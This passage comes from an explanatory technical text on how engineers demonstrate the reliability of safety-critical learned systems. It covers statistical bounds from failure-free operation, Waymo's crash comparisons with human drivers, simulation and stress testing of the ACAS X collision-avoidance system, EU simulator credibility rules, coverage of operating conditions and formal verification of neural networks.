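Littlewood and Strigini take the position of someone who has to decide whether to rely on the system, and ask how likely it is to run for another t hours without failing after t₀ hours without a failure.

The answer depends partly on what the observer believed beforehand. An observer who knows nothing might treat every value of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ failure-free hours, Bayes' theorem converts this flat starting point into the probability density t₀e^(−λt₀), which gives more weight to low rates. Averaging the survival probability e^(−λt) over that density gives

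P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a period without failures, the probability that a system will run equally long again without failing is one half. An observer who has seen 1,000 failure-free hours can be 99% confident about the next ten hours, but has only even odds of another thousand and about one chance in a thousand of another million. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first see a billion.

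An observer who begins with more confidence needs less testing, but then most of the final assurance comes from the initial belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in the million hours from the start. Other evidence might justify such a belief, and a safety case should combine that evidence with the test hours.

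The developer's history provides only weak grounds for confidence. If a development method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the probability that the next attempt will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. The developer must also show that the earlier systems were sufficiently reliable, which again takes a very long record. Finally, the developer must show that the new system resembles the earlier ones, and few learned systems have as many as ten close predecessors.

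Mechanical engineers can load a beam to twice its working stress and infer that it is safe at the normal load, because a beam's behaviour changes gradually. Software engineers cannot make a similar inference, because software has no comparable scale of stress and may fail on an input very close to one that it handled correctly.

In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini judged their basic message still valid but denied ever setting a numerical limit on what anyone can show. The limit varies with the system and the evidence available. They added that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, which shifts much of the doubt to the test equipment and the means of checking whether answers are correct.

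Some regulators have responded by relying less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini's original paper cites British guidance for nuclear plants, under which assessors could not assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free demands would support a claim at that limit, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, still highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

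### Deaths and injuries on the road

Statistical evidence works better for cars, because human drivers crash often enough for a large fleet's record to be compared with theirs. In 2013, crashes in the United States caused 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no worse than human drivers. Their formula is the 3/t bound with miles in place of hours. To show this for deaths, the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without one, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

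Both figures assume a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing the difference at 95% confidence. Showing the same advantage in injuries would take 161 million miles. When they wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Most were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the rest were in Austin and Atlanta. The approximate counts below follow from Waymo's published comparison with human drivers.

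| Type of crash | Waymo vehicles involved | Expected for average human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that federal rules require the company to file, and they include crashes that were someone else's fault. Analysts based the human figures on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding those on freeways. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because dense city streets have more crashes per mile.

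The difference between 183 crashes and 1,024 is far too large to be due to chance, since a count of 183 has a statistical uncertainty of about 15% either way. Even with the smaller counts of serious crashes, three against 58, the difference is far too large to be chance.

At the national average, 271 million miles of driving would cause about three deaths, and a fleet no safer than average would still have a 5% chance of causing none. Even a record of no deaths over that distance would therefore barely reach the usual standard of proof. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it says it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Its figures for serious-injury crashes include fatal ones, so at most three of the crashes in those figures were fatal. A fleet with one death would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim that a fleet with none could support after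 275 million.

Road testing can also fail to demonstrate the safety of a much safer fleet. If the fleet's true death rate were 80% below the national average, it would have only a 55% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

The record is short by aviation standards. At 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles take about 11 million hours. With no deaths in that time, the upper bound on the death rate would be about one per 3.6 million hours, nearly 300 times the rate allowed for a single catastrophic failure condition in an airliner.

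### How far to trust the comparison

Some of Waymo's choices in the analysis favour its cars. The company's analysts raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison also gives 82% without any such adjustment, so the main result does not depend on it.

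The human benchmark also includes old cars and drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is right for estimating the effect of replacing present-day traffic, but beating it does not show that the system drives better than an attentive person in a new car. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo cites, partly addresses this by comparing Waymo's cars with newer ones. Waymo's had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury than cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

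The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own study in July 2026. It covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's analysis also found a lower crash rate, but the two studies rank the cities differently. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the IIHS reductions as 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Waymo's figures for injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction, at 90%.

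The two studies cover different distances, and the IIHS's higher rate for Waymo suggests that it also counted milder crashes. Either could explain the difference in their results. Both studies support the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers where they operate, but they give much weaker support to any exact percentage for a particular city.

### What the calculation assumes

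The bound applies to future operation only if the test conditions resemble it. Pai's definition of failure probability shows why this matters so much for a network. Once engineers have frozen a network, it responds to any given input correctly every time or incorrectly every time. Its failure probability is

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

where the sum runs over all inputs x, 1(x) equals one if the network gets x wrong and zero otherwise, and P(x) is how often x occurs. Moving the same network to a new place changes P(x), and so changes the failure rate. Suppose a runway detector misses the runway on one snowy approach in a hundred. If one approach in a thousand is snowy, snow causes one miss in 100,000 approaches. At an airport where one approach in ten is snowy, it causes one in 1,000.

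Waymo's record covers a limited range of driving conditions. None of its five areas gets much snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles to make one. Time of day also affects crash risk, but the data on human mileage are too coarse for Waymo to adjust for it. These limits matter little if the cars stay within the same conditions, so any statement of a failure rate has to include the operational design domain.

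The calculation also treats each hour or mile as an independent trial. Pai's sign detector examines a sequence of 12 images before it confirms a sign. If one image is too dark to read, the next probably is as well, so a tester who counted 12 images of the same sign as 12 independent trials would greatly overstate the evidence. A thousand trips down one street on clear days also provide less information than a thousand trips down different streets in mixed weather. And since every car in a fleet runs the same network, an unusual event such as a city-wide power cut can put hundreds of them into the same unfamiliar situation at once, and millions of ordinary miles provide little evidence of how they would cope.

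A third assumption is that the system stays the same, but developers of learned systems often change them. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a correction can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it could be than the old one. In their view, the only way to become confident that a correction has done no harm is to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure. The concern is greater for a neural network, because retraining it to handle one situation can adjust all its weights and alter its responses in others.

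On the strictest view, miles driven before a software update don't count as evidence for the updated version. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions and argues that splitting them would leave too few for a reliable comparison. Quartz gives a total of just over 220 million miles through March 2026, so the fleet drove about 17 million miles a month in the following quarter. At Waymo's average rate, a version in service for one month would have about 11 injury crashes, compared with 64 for human drivers over the same distance, which is enough data to detect a serious deterioration. At the national average rate, only 0.2 deaths would be expected over that distance, so a single version's record would provide almost no evidence about deaths.

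Restarting the mileage count with each new version is probably too strict, since successive versions have much in common and the most recent miles make up a large part of the total. But a developer who wants credit for old miles has to show that the changes were harmless, using evidence other than those miles. Waymo does not claim otherwise. It evaluates each new version against acceptance criteria before release, and describes its crash statistics as a later check on that process.

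### What an average can hide

If an update introduced a fault that caused one additional fatal crash in every 100 million miles, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would rise from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles, too small a change to distinguish from chance. But if Waymo's death rate had previously matched the national average, the fault would nearly double it.

Averages can also hide changes in who gets hurt. Phil Koopman (2025) argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, that safety involves more than net failure rates. He lists concentrations of risk that matter for public acceptance, including negligent driving and risk transferred from one group to another. Waymo's breakdown shows no such transfer among the groups it covers. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The benefit was uneven, though. Injury crashes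 between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but front-to-rear collisions fell by only 48% and made up nearly half of those that remained.

Crash statistics leave out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash. If several driverless cars drove into a closed construction zone and stopped without hitting anything, the crash count would not change, although the same mistake could kill a road worker on another day. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have helped to cause them, because police records do not count untouched vehicles either.

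If a software defect caused the mistake, the manufacturer might have to recall the whole fleet. That fleet could still have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so a regulator needs both the overall injury crash rate and detailed accounts of individual incidents.

### Building the record in service

If nobody can collect enough evidence before release, the remaining option is to collect some afterwards. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and regulations that authorities revise on a schedule as results come in. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini also mention setting less stringent requirements for some systems early in their operational life. They describe this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and prefer it to claiming more than the technical evidence can prove.

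The obvious objection is that the public then takes part in the experiment, including pedestrians who never agreed to it. If a system has run for some time without failure and there is no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives even odds that it will fail before it has run that long again. No authority would accept those odds if the failure meant the loss of an airliner.

For cars, the risk is easier to justify, because the alternative is human drivers, who also kill people, and because injuries give early warning. Suppose a new fleet had injury crashes twice as often as human drivers in Waymo's cities. After 5 million miles, it would have had about 38 such crashes, compared with 19 for human drivers, and a regulator would very probably notice the difference. Even if the fleet's death rate were also double the national average, the expected number of deaths by then would be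 about 0.1. A regulator who limited the early mileage and stopped the trial at that point would prevent most of the harm.

Waymo cites further RAND research, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument for early release depends on the cars already being slightly safer, and nobody can show in advance that they will cause fewer deaths. Injury rates can make that plausible, provided that whatever reduces injuries also reduces deaths. But they would give no warning of a rare fault that kills people without first causing a series of minor crashes.

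The effectiveness of gradual release therefore depends on the quality of the monitoring and the authority's willingness to act on it. For example, an authority could withdraw permission for one type of road after incidents in which nobody was hurt, and let the cars keep driving on the others.

An aircraft developer can begin more cautiously with the shadow operations that EASA has proposed, in which the system runs during real flights but does not control the aircraft. This exposes the system to realistic inputs and adds almost no risk. However, the hours accumulate no faster, and shadow operations cannot show what would happen if the aircraft followed the system's advice.

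## Simulation

A simulator can show what happens when an aircraft follows a learned system's advice, which shadow operations cannot do. Computers can also run many encounters at once and skip the uneventful flying between them, so collecting 3 billion hours no longer takes a century. But an applicant who relies on the results has to argue separately that the real aircraft would behave the same way.

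### How a simulated result is made

For collision avoidance, engineers begin with a scenario distribution, which sets how often each kind of encounter occurs. A program randomly draws an encounter from it, which gives the starting positions, speeds and intended paths of two aircraft. Sensor models turn the true positions into the readings the equipment would receive, including typical errors. The system under test, which can be the actual flight software, takes these readings and issues advice. Models of the pilot and the aircraft then calculate the resulting movement, and the sensor models use the new positions to produce the next readings.

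This is a closed-loop simulation because the advice changes the aircraft's path. In an open-loop simulation, engineers play a recording to the system and note its advice, but the advice does not change the recorded paths. An open-loop run can reveal an unnecessary alert, but it cannot show whether a climb would have prevented a collision.

A failure criterion then separates safe runs from failed ones. Collision avoidance studies normally count near mid-air collisions as failures, so that they can treat each aircraft as a point instead of modelling its shape. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, puts the chance that such an event is an actual collision below one in ten. The estimated failure rate is the number of failed runs divided by the total.

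Small modeling choices can change the outcome of a run. The standard pilot model comes from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. It assumes that a pilot waits five seconds after the first advisory, then accelerates at 0.25 g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. Under this model, an aircraft in level flight that receives a climb advisory 25 seconds before the closest approach gains about 460 feet. If the pilot takes ten seconds to react, it gains only about 335 feet. The difference of about 125 feet is larger than the 100-foot vertical threshold for a near mid-air collision.

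### Sampling error and model error

The error in a simulated failure rate has two parts:

estimate − real rate = (estimate − simulated rate) + (simulated rate − real rate)

Here the simulated rate is the failure rate that an unlimited number of runs would give. The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks with more runs. If a system fails in one simulated encounter in 10,000, a million runs produce about 100 failures, enough to estimate the simulated rate to within about 20%. With a hundred million runs, the estimate is accurate to within about 2%.

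The second bracket is model error, which adding more runs does not change. Suppose that one real encounter in 1,000 is a kind the simulator never produces, such as an intruder that reports the wrong altitude, and that the system fails in a tenth of those. The real failure rate is then at least one in 10,000. If 30 million simulated encounters all end safely, the 3/t bound puts the simulated failure rate below one in 10 million, which is at least a thousand times lower than the real rate, and more safe runs would lower the bound further.

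Pai's formula for failure probability adds up the frequencies of all the inputs on which a system fails. A simulator can be wrong about how often an input occurs or about whether the system fails on it. Engineers can correct the frequencies by reweighting old results once they have better data on real traffic, but they need a better simulation model and new runs to correct errors about whether the system fails.

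### How ACAS X was evaluated

The designers of ACAS X tested its tables on encounters from statistical models of real traffic. The main US model comes from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Its makers searched the tracks for close encounters and fitted two Bayesian networks, which set out how each variable's probabilities depend on other variables. One network generates the starting state of both aircraft, and the other moves them forward step by step. The networks capture links between variables, such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes this model and several related encounter sets as generally accepted standards for measuring collision avoidance systems.

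The usual measure of safety is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, ran a development version of ACAS X and the existing TCAS on millions of identical encounters. The risk ratio, which is the share of the original risk that remains when the system is used, was 1.48% for ACAS X and 3.60% for TCAS.

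Some of the remaining near mid-air collisions were unresolved, meaning they would have happened without the system too, and others were induced, meaning they happened only because the system intervened. Induced events made up more than half of the remaining risk for ACAS X, at 0.81% against 0.67% for unresolved ones. The overall ratio can be low even if the system regularly creates danger in one kind of encounter, so the designers examined the induced cases separately.

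The air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL evaluated a later version, ACAS Xa, for EASA. The *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) used a European encounter model fitted to about 12 million flight hours of radar data. Where the radar data showed a TCAS advisory, the engineers removed its effect so that the simulated aircraft would not already be avoiding each other. They then simulated close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours.

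| Study | Encounters | Reported advantage of ACAS X over TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Holland and colleagues | Millions, from the US model | 59% lower risk ratio |
| EUROCONTROL, pilots follow the advisories | Equivalent to 30 billion flight hours, from the European model | 16% to 24% greater safety benefit |
| EUROCONTROL, one pilot does not | As above | About 47% greater safety benefit |

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports 17% to 54% fewer near mid-air collisions with ACAS X than with TCAS on several large encounter sets. All these results favour ACAS X overall, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on the encounters and the assumptions about pilots. EUROCONTROL also found that TCAS was slightly more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried collision avoidance equipment.

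Simulating 30 billion hours makes sampling error small but does little to reduce model error. All of the model's information about European traffic comes from radar data covering 12 million flight hours, 2,500 times fewer. A manoeuvre that occurs once in 50 million flight hours would have about a 79% chance of not appearing in that data. The model can combine familiar features in new ways, but it cannot supply a feature that was absent from the data. EUROCONTROL acknowledges this, comparing undiscovered weaknesses to black swans, and recommends monitoring ACAS Xa in service.

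Designers may also tune a system to its own test. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of adjustment over 15 months, in which the designers simulated the encounters, identified weak areas and changed the costs used to compute the tables. Testing on new random encounters from the same model would not show whether some of the improvement depended on that model's peculiarities. EUROCONTROL's separate European model therefore provides better evidence than another million US encounters would have.

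### Pilots who do not respond

The clearest known difference between these simulations and reality is in how pilots respond to advisories. The standard model assumes that they follow every one promptly. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, collects evidence of their actual responses. In 80,955 US encounters near large airports, pilots responded to 62% of initial advisories to climb or descend. In a European sample of 1,176 advisories of all kinds, pilots had ignored or contradicted 10% after eight seconds.

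Analysts usually account for this by running the simulation twice, once with both pilots responding and once with one of them ignoring the advice, and taking a weighted average:

P(R) = R · P(both respond) + (1 − R) · P(one does not)

where R is the response rate. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) ran 500,000 encounters with the current version of TCAS and found a risk ratio of 1.59% when both pilots responded and 9.61% when one did not. With a response rate of 90%, the average is 2.4%. With the 62% observed near US airports, it is 4.6%, nearly three times the figure for perfect pilots.

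The weighted average is still optimistic in one respect, because it leaves out encounters in which neither pilot responds. It also treats every response as equally quick and strong. The Dutch study instead varied the pilots' reactions and the sensor errors at random within each encounter. It often found higher probabilities of a near mid-air collision than the usual method did, and pilots' failure to respond contributed far more to the risk than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa.

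The study also found that the usual method underestimated the risk by more for ACAS Xa than for TCAS. Comparing two systems is generally safer than making an absolute claim about one, because an error in the encounter model tends to affect both and partly cancels out if they face the same encounters. Here, the error left by the simplification favoured ACAS Xa, the newer system. The study used a development version of ACAS Xa and a limited set of artificial encounters, so it does not overturn EUROCONTROL's conclusion, but it is a reason to doubt the exact percentages.

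### Checking the simulator against real flights

Engineers can measure some of the model error by flying the same encounters they simulate. During the development of ACAS Xa, test crews flew 279 scripted encounters in two major campaigns. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the team used the data to update and validate its simulation tools, and discovered several performance problems. Airline pilots then flew with the system across the United States for nine months. These flights showed that the traffic alerts and the software that tracks other aircraft needed further changes.

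For safety, the crews on these test flights flew only encounters in which the aircraft would stay well separated. The simulator's most important results, however, concern aircraft that pass within a few hundred feet of each other. Agreement between simulation and flight in the safe encounters makes the simulated results for dangerous ones more credible, but engineers still have to extrapolate from one to the other.

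Some parts of a system also receive much less simulated testing than others, so a total of simulated hours applies only to the components that the simulator exercised. EUROCONTROL tested the part of ACAS Xa that chooses the advice on the equivalent of billions of flight hours, but the tracking part had been validated on only tens of thousands of hours, often from flight trials. Two faults had recently appeared in the tracking software of TCAS units in service, despite careful validation, and finding and correcting them took more than a year.

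Real traffic also changes over time. Controllers at Maastricht told EUROCONTROL that some airliners now descend at Mach 0.65, when they used to expect at least Mach 0.75, and that the number of navigation points in their system had grown from about 2,000 to nearly 9,000 in ten years. For new kinds of aircraft, such as air taxis, there may be too few recorded flights to fit a model, so engineers have to rely on expert judgement. They can also write encounter sets for specific situations, such as another aircraft approaching a hovering one. These sets show whether the system can handle such encounters, but not how often they will occur.

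Collision avoidance is again unusually easy to simulate. The VerticalCAS networks take a few numbers as input, so a sensor model only has to add plausible errors to them. A simulator for testing a runway detector has to produce whole images, with glare, fog and worn paint. The detector may react to differences between simulated and real images that a person would not notice, so it could pass every simulated approach and still miss a real runway.

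### Searching for rare failures

If a near mid-air collision occurs in one encounter in a billion, ordinary random simulation needs billions of runs to estimate the rate. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing dangerous encounters more often than they would naturally occur, and counting each of them for less:

estimated rate = (1/N) · Σ 1(x) · P(x)/Q(x)

The sum runs over the N simulated encounters. As before, 1(x) equals one if the system fails and zero otherwise. P(x) is the natural probability of the encounter, and Q(x) is the probability with which the program drew it. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023), which simulates pilots spotting and avoiding each other by eye, uses weighted counts of this kind to calculate risk ratios.

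Suppose one encounter in 100,000 is a steep converging climb, and the system fails in a tenth of these and in no other encounters. Its failure rate is then one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million runs to produce 100 failures, which gives a standard error of 10%. If the program instead makes half of all encounters steep converging climbs, each failure counts as 1/50,000 of a failure, and about 1,900 runs give the same precision.

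That saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the system also fails in one in a million of the other encounters, which doubles its true failure rate. Only about 950 of the 1,900 runs simulate those other encounters, so the chance of seeing any of the additional failures is about one in a thousand. Nearly every such study would report half the true rate, with a misleadingly small margin of error. The cross-entropy method helps engineers choose Q by adjusting it over several rounds of simulation, but it can also miss a kind of failure if no early round comes close to it.

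Adaptive stress testing looks for failures without estimating their rate. A reinforcement learning program controls the disturbances in a simulated encounter, such as the intruder's manoeuvres. It receives a reward for causing a near mid-air collision and loses reward for using improbable disturbances, so it learns the most likely ways for the system to fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* applied the method to ACAS X, and other researchers have since used it on flight management and automated driving systems.

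Learned adversarial traffic can be used both to find crashes and to estimate how often they would happen. In 2023, Henry Liu's group at the University of Michigan trained simulated cars to make dangerous manoeuvres around an automated vehicle at the moments when these mattered most. The group then weighted the resulting crashes to estimate their frequency in ordinary traffic. It reported evaluating the vehicle 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic, including in trials that surrounded a real car on a test track with simulated vehicles. The estimated crash rate still depends on the model of ordinary driving used to calculate the weights.

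Without such weights, a count of failures is little help in estimating their rate. Suppose a search finds 40 failures in one system, each of which occurs once in 10 billion encounters, and four in another, each of which occurs once in 100 million. Together, the failures found in the second system occur ten times as often as those found in the first. Adding up the probabilities of distinct failures gives only a lower bound on the total rate, since the search may have missed others. Developers can use every failure to improve the design, but if a search finds none, they still have to show that the search was good enough to find failures if there were any.

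### Credibility rules for simulators

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets detailed criteria for trusting a simulator. It covers fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles that operate in a fixed area. Under the original text, which the Commission has since amended, the manufacturer documents in a "simulation handbook" what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need and whether it suits the purpose.

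| Subject | What the manufacturer must document |
|---|---|
| Management | Which version of the simulator produced each result, and how to repeat a random run exactly |
| People | Why the teams that validate and use the simulator are competent |
| Scope | Assumptions, known limits and the accuracy needed for each test |
| Verification | Correct code, small numerical errors and the parameters that affect results most |
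| Validation | Agreement with real measurements, such as positions, speeds or the moment braking begins |
| Uncertainty | The combined effect of errors in inputs, parameters and model structure, with safety margins to match |

Verification shows only that the program computes what its designers intended. Validation and uncertainty analysis address model error. The regulation does not set a numerical tolerance for either, so the manufacturer proposes and justifies one. The manufacturer must also choose enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs the same way in others, although no finite set of comparisons can prove this. To estimate the error due to a model's structure, the regulation suggests comparing different models where possible, but this comparison can miss errors the models share, such as the omission of black ice.

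The authority reviews the documents and may carry out physical tests of its own. It cannot approve a vehicle on simulation alone. It must conduct or witness a minimum set of track or road tests, where these fall within the vehicle's operational design domain, such as another car cutting in ahead or a pedestrian crossing the lane at 5 km/h. These tests can expose a poor simulator, but they are far too few to establish a failure rate. The regulation mentions one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible target. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, stress that this is only an example and that manufacturers may choose another measure. To support that target by driving alone, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death, so one that adopted it would probably rely heavily on the simulator.

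The UN regulation on automated driving also requires simulation to be credible. The *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), from UNECE, the UN commission that oversees vehicle rules, gives explanations and examples alongside the regulatory text. When governments discussed the draft regulation in March, a co-chair of the drafting group said that it relied less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on its other requirements, such as the safety case. This leaves room for judgement about how closely a simulator must match reality, and authorities in different countries could reach different answers.

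### Covering the operational design domain

Even a perfect simulator provides no evidence about conditions that nobody tests in it. EASA wants test data to be complete and representative of the operational design domain, and researchers at the German Aerospace Center have proposed a way to measure each. They tried both methods on simulated flights with VerticalCAS.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) divides each input into ranges and checks every combination to assess completeness. With 100 ranges of relative altitude, 32 of vertical speed for each aircraft, 60 of time and nine previous advisories, there are 55.3 million combinations. Treating the intruder's vertical speed as fixed and ignoring the previous advisory reduces this to 192,000.

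They then remove cells in which they consider a conflict impossible or unlikely. With *τ* seconds left and a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, the aircraft can come within 100 feet of each other's altitude only if their present difference is at most

h_max(τ) = 100 + (3,200/60) · τ feet

Ten seconds before the closest approach, this limit is about 630 feet, so larger differences need no test. Removing the cells with larger differences, and those in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, leaves 76,416 cells. The existing simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data but reached only 2,001 of these cells, or 2.6%. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage. The method lists the missing cells, which engineers can turn into new scenarios.

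For representativeness, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compare the data with a target distribution for each input. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

where P is the target share of each range and Q the observed share. It is zero for a perfect match, and the researchers treat 0.5 or more as a failure. The simulated relative altitudes filled about 90% of their ranges but scored 1.04, because most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero. A second measure, Cramér's V, rated the same data "good". The target was itself an assumption based on expert knowledge, so neither score shows how well the data match real traffic.

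Filling all 76,416 cells would still leave much untested. VerticalCAS uses a different network for each previous advisory, but the grid ignores the previous advisory, so a cell can count as covered when only one of the nine networks has run there. Covering every network separately would require 687,744 cells. The grid also leaves out states in which the aircraft are moving apart, where a faulty network could create a conflict by advising the pilot to turn back towards the intruder's altitude.

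A cell counts as covered after a single data point, even if the network's advice there was wrong. For this reason, Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. Each cell spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second, and the network may give different advice at different points within it. If a fault occupied 1% of a cell, one random test there would miss it 99 times out of 100. About 300 random tests per cell, or 23 million in total, would give a 95% chance of finding any particular fault of that size. That is feasible for VerticalCAS, but a network with ten inputs, each divided into 20 ranges, would have ten trillion cells. Smaller faults would also need more tests per cell.

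## Formal proof about a neural network

Random tests can miss a small fault that lies between the tested points. A verifier is a program that reasons about all the points in a region at once. Its user supplies a network f, a set X of inputs and a condition P on the outputs, and the verifier tries to decide whether

for every x in X, f(x) satisfies P

For VerticalCAS, X could be the set of all encounters in which the intruder is 200 to 400 feet above the ownship and 10 to 20 seconds away, and P could be the property that the network does not advise a climb. X contains infinitely many encounters, but a few inequalities define it, and the verifier works with those inequalities.

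Most verifiers search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates P. If the verifier finds one, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. If it shows that none exists, it has proved P. Otherwise it stops without an answer, usually because it has run out of time.

The software supplement DO-333 accepts only sound methods, which never report a false property as proven. A verifier that is also complete can prove every true property, given enough time. Soundness matters more in certification because an incomplete verifier can only leave the applicant without a proof, while an unsound one can supply a false proof.

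### From intervals to branch-and-bound

A network with two hidden units is enough to show the main methods. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The collision avoidance networks use ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the specification is that y is never negative.

Interval bound propagation, the method that requires the least computation, passes ranges through the network layer by layer. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so the first unit's output does too. The second unit receives a number between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first gives −1 ≤ y ≤ 2, which is true but too loose to prove the specification. The calculation allows the first unit to output 0 while the second outputs 1, which cannot happen because both depend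 on the same sum.

Splitting on the sign of the second unit's input removes the problem:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, the second unit outputs zero and y = x₁ + x₂, which cannot be negative.
- If x₁ + x₂ > 1, both units are active and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1.

The two cases cover every input, so y is never negative. Exact solvers also split the problem into cases. Once they have fixed the sign of every unit, the network is a linear function, and standard linear programming can settle each case. But n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 units.

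Linear bound propagation often avoids splitting by replacing each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. For inputs z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. The second unit therefore outputs at most (x₁ + x₂)/2, and

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂)/2 = (x₁ + x₂)/2 ≥ 0

This proves the specification without any split, because the bound still depends on the inputs. A verifier can give the line below the ReLU any slope α between 0 and 1. A slope of 0 gives y ≤ 2, and a slope of 1 gives y ≤ 1, which is the true maximum. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, tunes these slopes automatically.

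In deep networks, looseness in one layer's bounds carries over into the next, so the final bounds may be too loose to prove or disprove the property. A branch-and-bound verifier computes quick bounds and, if they are too loose, divides the problem in two and bounds each half again. It discards any part where the bounds prove the property and keeps dividing the rest. A graphics processor can bound many parts at the same time.

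The verifier can divide a problem by the sign of a unit or by cutting an input's range in half. Cutting inputs works well for a network with five inputs, since halving every range gives only 32 boxes. For an image with 3,072 colour values, halving every range would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers usually split on units instead.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Verifying collision avoidance networks was an early success for exact solving. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, when dedicated verifiers could handle only 10 to 20 hidden units. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers. Its five inputs are the intruder's distance, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.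 Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

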